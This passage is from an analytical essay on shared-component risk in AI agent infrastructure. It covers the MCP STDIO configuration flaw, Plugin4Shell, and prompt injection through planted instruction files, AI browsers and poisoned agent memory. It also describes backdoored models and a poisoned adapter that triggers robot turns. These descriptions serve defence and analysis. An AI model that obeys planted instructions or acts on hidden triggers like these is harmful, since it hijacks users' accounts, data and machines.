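Download counts can overstate or understate how many agents are running. A team whose automated tests reinstall the Python kit 50 times a day generates about 1,500 downloads a month, possibly for a single agent. But a company can also download a package once, build it into a disk image and copy that to a thousand machines. The all-time totals are also uncertain because npm, the registry that distributes the TypeScript kit, does not publish them. *All Repositories*, a tracker of MCP's code, keeps its own running sum and advises readers to treat it only as a trend.

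Scans count systems more directly, but only those that an outsider can reach. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-mapping company Censys, reports 12,520 reachable MCP services on April 28, 2026, and more than 21,000 by May 6. Censys had begun scanning for MCP only on April 24, so much of this growth probably came from better coverage. Half a billion downloads a month is about 24,000 for each of those 21,000 servers. Scans miss the many other servers that run on private machines, but the ratio shows roughly how far apart download counts and scan counts are.

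Censys also compared the servers by the names of their tools. About 43% offered exactly the same set as at least one other server, while 48% offered a unique set. The most common server name, LangGraph, was used by 362 services, or just under 3%. So no server package dominates the public internet the way Windows dominated home computers. Any monoculture is more likely to be one level down, in the kits, which comparing tool names cannot reveal.

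### The OX Security case

In April 2026 OX Security published *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* and several companion pieces about a weakness at that level. OX sells software security products, and its post announces that they now detect this weakness. The flyingpenguin post reports many details of OX's full paper, and its author also promotes a security product for agents.

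#### The flaw

An MCP server can run on the same machine as the client and exchange text with it through the operating system's standard input and output, which MCP calls STDIO. The client has to start this server, and the official MCP libraries do so by running a command taken from configuration. Anyone who controls the configuration can therefore choose which command runs.

On a personal laptop this is ordinary, because the owner writes the configuration and could run any program anyway. It becomes dangerous when a product lets someone else change the configuration. Some of the products OX examined had a publicly reachable web page for adding MCP servers. Others were coding assistants that could edit their own configuration file, so a prompt injection might change it. An attacker who succeeds can hijack the agent software rather than just make it fail, running programs with all its privileges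 and taking the keys and data it holds.

OX's researchers first noticed the behavior in GPT Researcher. They assumed LangChain's adapter caused it, then traced it to the official MCP code. According to flyingpenguin, all ten official kits behave the same way. A developer who moved from the Python kit to the Java kit would therefore still have the weakness.

MCP's SDKs rely on the application to keep untrusted users away from the configuration, and do not check that it does. ROS 1 similarly relied on the network to keep untrusted users out.

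#### OX's figures

OX gives three headline figures: more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

The first figure appears to be the sum of three download counts that flyingpenguin lists: 73 million for the official Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM (a gateway to many model providers) and 22 million for FastMCP (a library for building servers), or 152 million in total. Because LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the official kit, one installation can count toward two of these totals.

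The second comes from the search engine Shodan, where OX Security found 7,374 servers. OX calls them publicly accessible, although flyingpenguin describes them as confirmed vulnerable. Shodan can show that a program is online, but usually not whether an outsider could change its configuration. The evidence is stronger for LangFlow, a tool for building agents. OX found 915 copies online and reports that every version let outsiders change the configuration without a proper login.

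The figure of 200,000 is an estimate, about 27 times the number OX found through Shodan. OX's main post calls these systems "vulnerable instances", while OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* makes the weaker claim that they are "exposed servers". Censys's total for reachable MCP services in early May was about a tenth of the 200,000 estimate, but the two are not directly comparable because Censys counted MCP servers and OX was mainly concerned with the products that launch them.

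OX reports that its researchers ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers in their own tests. flyingpenguin writes that the team took over thousands of public servers, but OX claims only the six in its summaries.

OX also tested whether a poisoned package could get into the marketplaces where users find MCP servers. Nine of the 11 it tried accepted its test submission. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, reports that the submission was harmless, that GitHub's registry refused it, and that Cline's did not respond. Most of the marketplaces OX tried would therefore have been open to a malicious server, though users would still have had to install it.

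#### Ten products and their repairs

OX Security's main post lists ten products and gives a status for each. The table shows these statuses beside the details in the company's later *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*.

| Product | CVE in the main post | Status in the main post | Details in the later advisory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Reported | Affected up to 3.4.4, then the latest version |
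| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Patched | Fixed in stable version 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported | All versions affected |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported | Version 4.3.1 affected |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched | All versions affected, with a note that this will change |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported | All versions affected |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Reported | All versions affected, but not the official hosted service; CVE-2026-30616 |
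| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning | All versions affected; warning to users from 0.72.0 |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported | All versions affected |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched | Hosted service fixed; version 0.15.0, then the latest, affected |

Three of the ten had a patch, one had added a warning, and the other six were only "reported". The main post gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number, probably by mistake, since the advisory has a separate one for Jaaz. Anyone tracking repairs by CVE number might therefore think Bisheng's patch also covered Jaaz.

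Even a project marked "patched" may be only partly fixed. DocsGPT had repaired its hosted service, but people who ran the open-source version themselves apparently still had the flaw. All these statuses come from OX, and maintainers may have released fixes that OX did not record.

Besides those ten, The Hacker News lists Flowise, and the advisory adds LangBot. The advisory also describes LangFlow and Letta, which had no CVE numbers. In total, OX made more than 30 disclosures and counted over 200 affected open-source projects. Some maintainers were slow to respond. OX reported the flaw to LangFlow on January 11, 2026. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the maintainers did not acknowledge it directly until March 18, 66 days later.

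Other researchers had already reported the same kind of flaw in five products, including Cursor, LibreChat and MCP Inspector, each as a separate finding. With OX's twelve, that makes 17 CVE entries, and OX lists none for the MCP kits themselves. Someone reading the public catalogue could easily miss what these bugs have in common.

#### Anthropic's answer

OX contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026. Anthropic replied that STDIO servers were meant to work this way and added, as flyingpenguin quotes, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". ITPro quotes another statement to OX, in which Anthropic rejected the report because changing the file "requires explicit user permission". That answer is reasonable for most coding assistants, which ask the user before they edit their configuration, but it does not cover a web product whose configuration page is open to strangers, because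 nobody asks the owner's permission there.

The Model Context Protocol project gives fuller reasons on its security page. A client and a local server may run with the same privileges, so a malicious server can already execute any code once the client has started it. The project warns that STDIO "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. This position has considerable merit, because a function for starting programs has to run some command, and an attacker who can rewrite the configuration on someone's laptop has usually broken in already.

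The project also expects applications to protect their users. The security company Cantina quotes a rule requiring clients to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. It also quotes a March 2026 note in which the maintainers acknowledged that STDIO means arbitrary local execution. But the kits do not enforce the approval rule. OX complained that a developer who passes a stranger's input straight to the function gets no warning.

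LangChain and FastMCP answered OX much as Anthropic had. LangChain said that application authors were responsible for checking untrusted input, and FastMCP said that STDIO starts programs by design. Developers at each layer left the check to those at the layer above, and it eventually fell to small projects such as GPT Researcher, which had not made it. Some application makers also rejected OX's reports, saying that their products exist to run users' code or do so inside a sandbox. OX agreed that a sandbox protects other users' data but pointed out that an attacker could still steal computing power.

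After OX's first report, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters, but flyingpenguin points out that this changed the documentation and not the code. None of the changes the MCP project listed for its July 2026 revision concerns how local servers start, and Kale argues that the revision moves more of the security work from the protocol to developers. No post title or summary in the project's blog list, *21 posts tagged mcp*, addresses OX's finding, although the list includes several posts newer than the one announcing the July revision. The project's Security Interest Group does list the isolation of STDIO processes among its topics.

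#### Would one change upstream protect everyone?

OX replied that "Developers are not security engineers" and that a single change to the official kits would instantly protect every project built on them. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic still maintained those kits after giving MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, so it could make that change.

"Instantly" is too strong, because each application would first have to adopt the new version of the kit. The amount of protection would then depend on which of OX's proposals Anthropic had chosen.

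One proposed upstream fix was a list of permitted commands. OX's own evidence counts against this, because Flowise and Upsonic had already built such lists and the researchers got past both. The Flowise case, which flyingpenguin treats as proof that the problem cannot be left to developers, is equally a reason to doubt that a similar filter would work better upstream.

Another proposal was for the kits to start only servers described in a prepared manifest. This would help web products a lot, because a stranger could choose only from servers the developer had set up. It would do less against a malicious package. A software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article pointed out that an attacker who supplies both the server and the command can put the harmful code in the server. OX also wanted marketplaces to verify who had written each package, which addresses that problem but is not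 a change to the kits. A strict manifest might also break products that need to start arbitrary local servers. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggested a fix of this kind would not be easy.

The most modest proposal was a setting, labeled as dangerous, that developers would have to switch on before a command could come from variable input. It would not stop attacks on products where developers had switched it on, and some would do that without thinking. But the others would need only add one line of code, and the label would warn them as they made the mistake. Since so many teams made the same mistake with the same function, this is probably the strongest part of OX's case.

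### How far one attack could spread

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project acknowledges that the same flaw can affect several of its software development kits (SDKs). Its security page attributes many vulnerabilities to shared patterns or to "spec-level behavior that multiple SDKs implement the same way". When someone reports a flaw in one SDK, its maintainers have to check whether the others have it too, so that the fixes can be released together.

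The servers that organizations run can also share a flaw. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026), based on an account from the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, reported that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital department and an Indonesian city had all fixed the same server-side request forgery flaw in their MCP servers. Such a flaw lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. Five separate repairs of one flaw fit the monoculture argument, although separate teams can make the same mistake without sharing any code.

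Systems that share a weakness may still need different attacks. Slammer could attack every target in the same way, but OX's researchers had to study each of the six live platforms before they could run a command on it, because each had connected MCP differently. Some products had no route for an outsider, and others asked the user first. This is closer to the binomial failure rate model, in which a shared shock hits only some systems, than to the simple beta factor model.

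Common-mode risk is greatest among copies of a single product, because they are much more alike. An attack that works on one copy of LangFlow will probably work on others with the same settings. But by OX's figures, it could have reached about 915 public machines, not 200,000.

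## The case that one shared component is safer than many different ones

Copies of one product are open to the same attack, but many security specialists think agent developers would make security worse if they tried to avoid this by using different software or writing their own.

Suppose a hundred companies stop using the official MCP kit and each writes a private replacement. A flaw in one replacement affects only one company. But outside researchers study the official kit, and its maintainers have a process for handling their reports. A private replacement may have only the two programmers who wrote it to maintain it, and they may have moved on to other work. If each team makes five mistakes that a careful reviewer would have caught, the hundred companies have 500 flaws between them and nobody is looking for them. A repair to the official kit would be available to all hundred companies,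 but now each has to repair its own replacement.

The security expert Bruce Schneier co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, the 2003 report that warned about dependence on Windows, but later saw several problems with its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), on his blog Schneier on Security, he wrote that "a single operating system locked down by experts is far more secure" than two that less expert staff have set up. He also thought that two was too few to help much. A company can realistically run two operating systems or buy routers from three vendors, far fewer than the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers grow. He added that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so a second product may give attackers another way in.

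Suppose, hypothetically, that a gateway has a 10% chance of a break-in each year. A company that puts all its agents behind one gateway has a 10% chance of losing all of them. If it splits them evenly between two unrelated gateways, the chance of losing all of them falls to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%. The expected loss is the same. The split would suit a hospital that can keep running on half its agents, but not a bank that would be in serious trouble after any break-in. If staff configure two products less carefully than one, so that each gateway's risk rises to 15%, the chances of losing all agents and at least half become about 2% and 28%, and the expected loss rises by half.

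### Which attacks variety stops

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the usual view of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads". They considered how attackers would react to different defenses and concluded that a monoculture makes sense if people combine it with automated diversity.

In automated diversity, a tool changes the internals of each copy of a program but not what the program does. The scrambling that Microsoft planned for Windows Vista is an example. The maintainers still review one body of source code, and the operator still learns one set of settings. Schneider and Lala (2009), introducing a group of articles on the subject, described the aim as making it hard for a single piece of malware to cause widespread damage.

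As with Vista, this does not stop attacks on what every copy does by design. Birman and Schneider's workshop report, *Security Risks from a Software Monoculture*, treats "trust attacks", which abuse the trust one part of a system places in another, as a separate problem that needs its own defense. Stolen tokens, poisoned releases, prompt injection and the weakness that OX Security reported in the MCP kits all fit that description.

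The compromise therefore suits robots better than agents. Some of the DDS flaws were errors in handling malformed messages that might have let an attacker run code, and randomizing the memory layout can make such errors much harder to exploit. Much agent middleware is written in Python or TypeScript, which manage memory automatically, so such errors are less common there.

### What a library can know about its caller

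Library authors also defend shared components by dividing responsibility between the library and the application that uses it. A general-purpose library cannot determine which inputs its caller trusts, because the owner of a laptop and a stranger on a website may send it the same command. Only the application can distinguish between them.

Anthropic, LangChain and FastMCP all gave OX some version of this answer. In *It's not a bug, it's spec*, a developer's personal post, Kwon reports that Google and Microsoft took a similar position on their own coding tools. Like Anthropic, both companies declined to issue CVEs for a flaw of this class, arguing that the user has to give permission. Kwon objects that in practice, giving permission often means no more than installing the tool.

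The library's maintainers are right that the final check has to be in the application. But if they leave this to their users, each application needs its own private check, written by a small team and reviewed by few outsiders, which is what advocates of shared components warn against. OX's proposed setting, labeled as dangerous, would fit the case for sharing better, because every application that adopted the new version would benefit.

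### Do independent programs fail independently?

The gateway example assumed that two unrelated products fail for unrelated reasons. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At the time, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program, running the versions side by side and taking a majority vote. The Airbus A310 already used two separate programs to control its slats and flaps.

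In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students wrote 27 versions of a program in Pascal from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program was for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before it counted as finished. The sets were different so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version.

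Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more random cases. For each case, they compared the version's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests in an earlier project. They counted any difference as a failure.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, only about 127 cases would have had multiple failures. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption of independence.

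The experiment's data show that variety helped a great deal, although people often cite the experiment as evidence against variety. The table compares pairs of programs using counts from the experiment.

| Pair of programs | Cases in which both fail, per million |
| --- | --- |
| Average pair, if failures were independent | 0.4 |
| Average pair in the experiment | 13 |
| Two copies of the same version, on average | 702 |

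The average pair of versions failed together about 36 times as often as it would have if failures were independent. Two copies of one program, however, would have failed together 54 times as often as the average pair, so the beta factor (β) was about 0.02 for the average pair, against 1 for identical copies. No test case caused more than eight of the 27 versions to fail.

These rates come from random inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and cares more about whether several versions contain the same fault. In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. One Virginia version failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine version also failed on all of them. An attacker who found any of those inputs could have used it unchanged against both programs.

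The students had not copied each other. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made.

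These results also give some support for standardizing. If everyone had used one of the six flawless versions, nobody would have had a failure in the million cases, though if they had all used the worst version, they would have failed together 9,656 times. All 27 versions had passed their acceptance tests, so a buyer relying on those tests could not have told the best from the worst. Standardizing on one component works well when people can tell which one is good, and years of public use and review are one way to find out.

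The experiment covered one small problem, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. They concluded that writing several versions might bring less reliability than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later study by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still called the approach "a debatable topic".

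The experiment may make variety look safer than it is. Knight and Leveson attributed none of the common faults to the specification, which an earlier project had helped to debug. In DDS, by contrast, every implementation inherited the standard's discovery flaw, so a robot maker that bought two products would have had the flaw in both. Two MCP kits could likewise share a flaw in the MCP specification.

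### Plugin4Shell

A case from September 2026 resembles the experiment, but with four companies instead of students. Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, can install add-ons called plugins from online marketplaces. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one exact version so that it doesn't change after someone has reviewed it.

The security company AIR found that Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not enforce these pins properly. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the reviewed version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's source could therefore make an agent install different code while the pin still appeared to hold. The user did not have to do anything, and the new code would run with all of the user's access.

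AIR sells protection for agent add-ons, and it says in its post that customers of two of its products were not affected, so the makers' responses are a useful check on its account.

| Agent | Maker's response by late September 2026 | Public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, in June | AIR reports that Anthropic confirmed the fix; the release notes do not mention it |
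| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's list of changes includes a check of pinned plugins |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No matching entry in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring the product |

The evidence in the last column comes mainly from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the makers' own pages on September 27 and found no CVE and no security advisory from any of the four. Constantin's September 21 news report, also titled *Plugin4Shell* (2026), gives the same status for all four products. OpenAI's entry is the best public confirmation that the flaw was real, because it describes the missing check. AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents" is at most a count of exposed systems. To compromise one, an attacker would have needed control of a plugin its user had installed.

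The four agents probably did not inherit the flaw from common plugin code. AIR describes it as one design mistake that every major lab made, and Gemini CLI got the check wrong in a slightly different way from the others. The agents did share Git, the program most developers use to store and fetch versions of their code. All four makers trusted Git to deliver the version they asked for and did not check the result. This is closer to the students' mistake with the three points than to an inherited flaw.

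ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports another such case from that year. Researchers at the security company Wiz found one class of flaw in six coding assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Amazon Q Developer. It could let a malicious project make an assistant act outside the folder it was supposed to stay in. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high-severity or critical and fixed it, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

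The security company AISLE found the same flaw in three code editors, VS Code, Cursor and Google Antigravity. Shared code is a more likely explanation, because Cursor and Antigravity are both built on VS Code's source. All three have since received a fix.

Plugin4Shell complicates both sides of the argument. Four rival companies with large security teams made the same mistake, so buying agents from different makers would not have protected a customer. But if the four had used a common plugin installer, one repair, which Constantin describes as a single line of code, would have fixed the flaw for all of them. Instead, each company had to decide separately what to do, and by late September only two had produced a fix.

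### A repair has to be made and installed

A single repair helps only if someone makes it. When many products share a component, one group of maintainers decides for all of them what counts as a flaw. The MCP project decided that starting local programs from configuration was intended behavior, so it stayed in all ten kits. If a hundred teams had written their own kits, some would probably have added a check, but many would not have, and nobody would have told them they needed one.

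A maker may also stop supporting a product. Gemini CLI will not get a fix for Plugin4Shell, so its users have to move to a different agent.

Users then have to install the fix, and they may see no reason to hurry. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179, for example, covered dropped connections and scrolling but did not mention a security fix. Yet announcing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the weakness. If 1,000 systems share a component and the owners of 700 update within a month, the other 300 still have a flaw that anyone can now study. For those 300, the shared component may be more dangerous than an obscure one that no attacker has examined.

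### What variety costs, and where it might pay

For an operator, the most immediate drawback of variety is the extra work. RedMonk's *Monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that a company with two desktop systems has to watch for flaws in both, and asked how that made it more secure. Staff at a company with two agent gateways likewise have to read two sets of security notices, maintain two configurations and test every agent against both.

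It may also be hard to find enough different products. Bradner (2004) calculated that if an organization split its computers among ten vendors that shared no code, a flaw in one system would put only about a tenth of them at risk. But he thought finding more than three suitable vendors would be nearly impossible, and called the talk of monocultures "accurate but irrelevant". Agent developers have more frameworks and gateways to choose from than buyers of operating systems had in 2004. However, products with different names may contain the same code. For example, LiteLLM and FastMCP both contain the official MCP kit.

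Writing one's own alternative used to be even less practical, because several versions of a program cost several times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to create and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. This weakens the objection about cost, but the versions may still not be independent. A team that asks the same model for five versions may get the same misunderstanding five times. The finding that nine language-model judges were worth only about two independent votes suggests this, although judging differs from programming. Someone also has to maintain all five versions for as long as they are in use.

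The costs and benefits vary a lot between layers. The ratings of cost here are rough judgments.

| What the operator varies | Main benefit | What remains shared or exposed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP development kit | Avoids programming errors in one kit | Flaws in the specification and behavior that all kits copy | High |
| Model provider | Work continues through an outage | Prompt injections that work on both models | Medium |
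| Gateway or server host | Work continues through an outage | Keys stored at either one | Medium |
| Date of each update | Limits a poisoned release | Late updaters stay open to known flaws for longer | Low |
| Credentials | One stolen key does not open every system | Every flaw in the software | Low |

A second gateway or model provider helps most when the main worry is an outage. It does less against hijacking, and if both gateways hold live keys, attackers have two places to steal them from. Keeping the second gateway switched off until it is needed removes part of that risk, but staff then have to test regularly that it still works.

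Staggering updates adds little work because the operator still runs only one product. Suppose a company with 1,000 agents updates 50 of them on the day of a release and the rest three days later. If someone discovers within two days that the release is poisoned, only 50 agents will have installed it. However, the other 950 also get every genuine security fix three days late, so the company needs a way to skip the delay when attackers are already using a flaw.

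## The case that the model and its access matter more than the middleware

Spare gateways and staggered updates protect an operator against faults in the middleware, but not when the middleware works correctly and carries out a wrong command from the model. On the third view, agents are most likely to fail together because their models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text, and because their owners have connected them to email, files and payment systems.

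Suppose two companies run the same agent on the same middleware, but one company's agent can only look up invoices, while the other's can also pay them. A misleading document fools either agent half the time. Better middleware would not change how often they are fooled, but removing the second agent's ability to pay invoices would eliminate most of the possible loss.

### A genuine sender with a harmful message

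A prompt injection can come from a genuine sender and succeed even when everything except the model works as designed. Suppose the supplier's note on the clerk's invoice asks for the payment to go somewhere else. The supplier is allowed to send invoices, and the middleware delivers the note accurately and in a valid format. If the model treats the note as a request from its owner, it proposes a payment with the right tool name and properly formed inputs, and the agent's credential allows the payment.

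A certificate can expose a forged message, such as a speed command from an intruder posing as the planning node on a ROS network. A certificate on the invoice would only confirm that it came from the supplier. Checking the format would not help either, since the note is ordinary text in a field meant for ordinary text. The note is harmful because of its meaning, which the layers below the model do not examine.

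The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure to separate directives from data "instruction boundary collapse" and lists it among six basic design failures that explain why the same threats recur in different agents. Programmers dealt with a similar problem in databases by sending a query and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of text. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but does not guarantee that it won't.

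### Attacks on agents from rival makers

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity showed that attackers could take over five AI browsers through ordinary content, such as an email or a calendar invitation. The built-in assistants in these browsers read pages and click for the user. Notebookcheck lists the five as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot Edge, and reports that the victim did not have to click anything. According to CTech, a hijacked assistant acts with the user's identity, permissions and connected accounts. Its requests to a bank or email provider would therefore look like valid requests from the customer.

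In October 2026 Forever Security, which sells protection against such attacks, reported that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious package. The agent was following a planted instruction file, the kind of plain-text document developers use to tell coding agents how to work on a project.

The company's researchers then tested two products. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, and that Anthropic's Claude Code followed a different planted file about 50% of the time. Most of the tests used a harmless program in place of the malware. The two rates do not fairly rank the products because the files contained different instructions, though the researchers did find Claude much harder to fool.

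The need for two files also limits what the finding shows about common-mode failure. Both products had the same kind of weakness, but the researchers did not demonstrate one text that hijacked both. Still, if one planted file reached 1,000 users of the same agent under the conditions tested, a 90% success rate would mean about 900 hijacks, and a 50% rate about 500. Even at a 50% rate, four independent attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time.

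Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that about half of the firm's customers run a coding agent in the folder where the planted file appeared. These customers are companies, and a company may count even if only one employee does this, so the figure shows that the practice is common but not how many agents are exposed.

Forever calls the problem "a property of how agents work" and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. This is probably right about the model's tendency to follow instructions, but too pessimistic about this attack. Websites can save files to that folder without the user's approval, so the two companies could change the software around the model to stop their agents from trusting instruction files there.

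Other cases suggest that the weakness extends beyond one kind of file. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes agents from three makers that installed code because documentation files pointed to it. The researchers found 120 web domains with references to unclaimed names that an attacker could have registered. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for this kind of attack.

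Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL showed that harmful text can spread from agent to agent through files that agents keep and reread as part of their instructions, as The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports. Such text could spread through a fleet without any flaw in its middleware. However, adding a one-paragraph warning to the agents' instructions cut the spread to almost zero, so reducing a shared weakness in models does not always require a new model.

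### The four findings of July 2026

Within about ten days in July 2026, four research teams published separate findings about the security of AI agents. Constantin (2026) argued in *AI agent security* that all four findings revealed the same underlying flaw: outsiders can exploit a model's mistakes once it can act and has access to someone's email, calendar and memory.

The security company Adversa AI summarizes the common cause as the "lethal trifecta", a term used by the software developer Simon Willison for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, find confidential data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this leak, although an agent that cannot send data out might still delete it.

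The findings were more varied than the idea of one flaw suggests:

| Subject | Finding | Type of problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension could trigger nine built-in tasks with a fake click | Missing check on who made the request |
| Personal agents with long-term memory | An email could plant false information that lasted into later sessions | Prompt injection |
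| Open-weight models | Researchers cheaply trained a model to write code with hidden weaknesses | Poisoned model |
| Connectors for Claude and ChatGPT | Tools and permissions changed after a company had approved them | Unreviewed change, without any attack |

Only the memory attack is clearly prompt injection. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* that even a model trained to ignore outside instructions stored the false information 49% of the time. This supports the view that the weakness lies in the models and that training has not removed it.

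The Claude for Chrome case is much closer to the history of ROS. Manifold Security found that the extension accepted requests without checking that a person had made them, just as a ROS 1 master accepts any program that contacts it. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports that Manifold told Anthropic about the flaw on May 21 and that the version released on July 7 still had it, after eight updates. The repair is an ordinary software check, but the flaw was serious because the assistant had access to Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

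The poisoned model came from researchers at the security company Semgrep, according to RT en Español's *¿Está su asistente de IA de su lado?* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Constantin's article. Anyone who downloaded such a model would get its weakness, however carefully they had chosen the rest of their software.

From mid-May to the end of June, PromptArmor's *Claude and GPT connectors change every 9 minutes* tracked the connectors already available in Claude and ChatGPT and found that 37% had changed. Some changes can add tools or give an agent new rights, such as permission to delete files, and users are rarely notified or asked to consent again. Connectors are part of the middleware, so changes to them can expand an agent's access without anyone misleading its model.

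Together, the four findings support the claim about access better than the claim about models. Broad access made each attack on an assistant worse, but the attackers got in by different routes, some of which better middleware could have closed.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If unrelated models make the same mistakes, a company that buys from two providers gains less protection than it expects. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models for shared mistakes, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions and a résumé-screening task of their own.

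For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This avoids giving two good models credit for agreeing on correct answers.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

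Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when from different companies. Based on the regression for Helm, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time.

A product's name may also not show what it has in common with other products. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who bought both for variety might therefore have gained almost none.

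These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often one fails when the other does, so they are not values of the beta factor, β. Random guessing is also a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, which may explain some of the agreement among the best models.

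Kim and colleagues cite two other teams that reached similar results at about the same time. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Wenger and Kenett found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other more than people's do. None of the three studies tested whether the same prompt injection would hijack different models.

Whether variety would help against prompt injection also depends on how an operator uses it. Less correlated errors help when one model checks another, but hurt when each can act on its own. Suppose a text fools each of two models half the time. If either model can make a payment alone, the attack succeeds 75% of the time when their errors are independent, compared with 50% when they always fail together. If both must approve the payment, the attack succeeds 25% of the time when their errors are independent, and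 still 50% when they always fail together.

### A valid command to a ROS 2 robot

Language models now control some ROS 2 robots, so researchers can observe a model failure and a robot's middleware in the same system. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on robots run by large AI models, describe the path from a person's instruction to a movement as a chain of functions. In simplified form:

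plan = G(instruction, observations)

action = Π(observations, plan)

motor command = K(action, robot's current state)

A language model often performs the planning step, G. The policy, Π, chooses an action that fits the plan, and the controller, K, turns that action into a movement the robot can physically make. ROS carries the results between these parts. If the plan is harmful, the policy and the controller can both work correctly and still produce a harmful movement.

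Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested such a failure at Purdue University in *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026). A model translated a user's words into speed commands, which a ROS 2 control node sent to a simulated robot and a small wheeled car. The researchers gave the model a poisoned adapter, an add-on file that changes how a model behaves. The adapter made the model order a left turn whenever the user's instruction contained a certain phrase, even if the user had asked for something else.

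Across four models, the attack succeeded 83% of the time on average. With ordinary instructions, the robots still did the right thing in more than 93% of cases, so an owner might not have noticed anything wrong. The attack's commands had the correct format and came from the usual node. Xie and Wei-Kocsis argue that such commands would raise no alarm in the middleware, but they assumed that ROS 2 was working as designed and did not test a monitoring system. SROS2 would probably not have stopped the turn, because the control node's job requires permission to send speed commands.

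The attack shows that reliable middleware can deliver a compromised model's commands to the motors. Because it used a poisoned release rather than a prompt injection, it does not indicate how often a stranger's text could hijack a robot.

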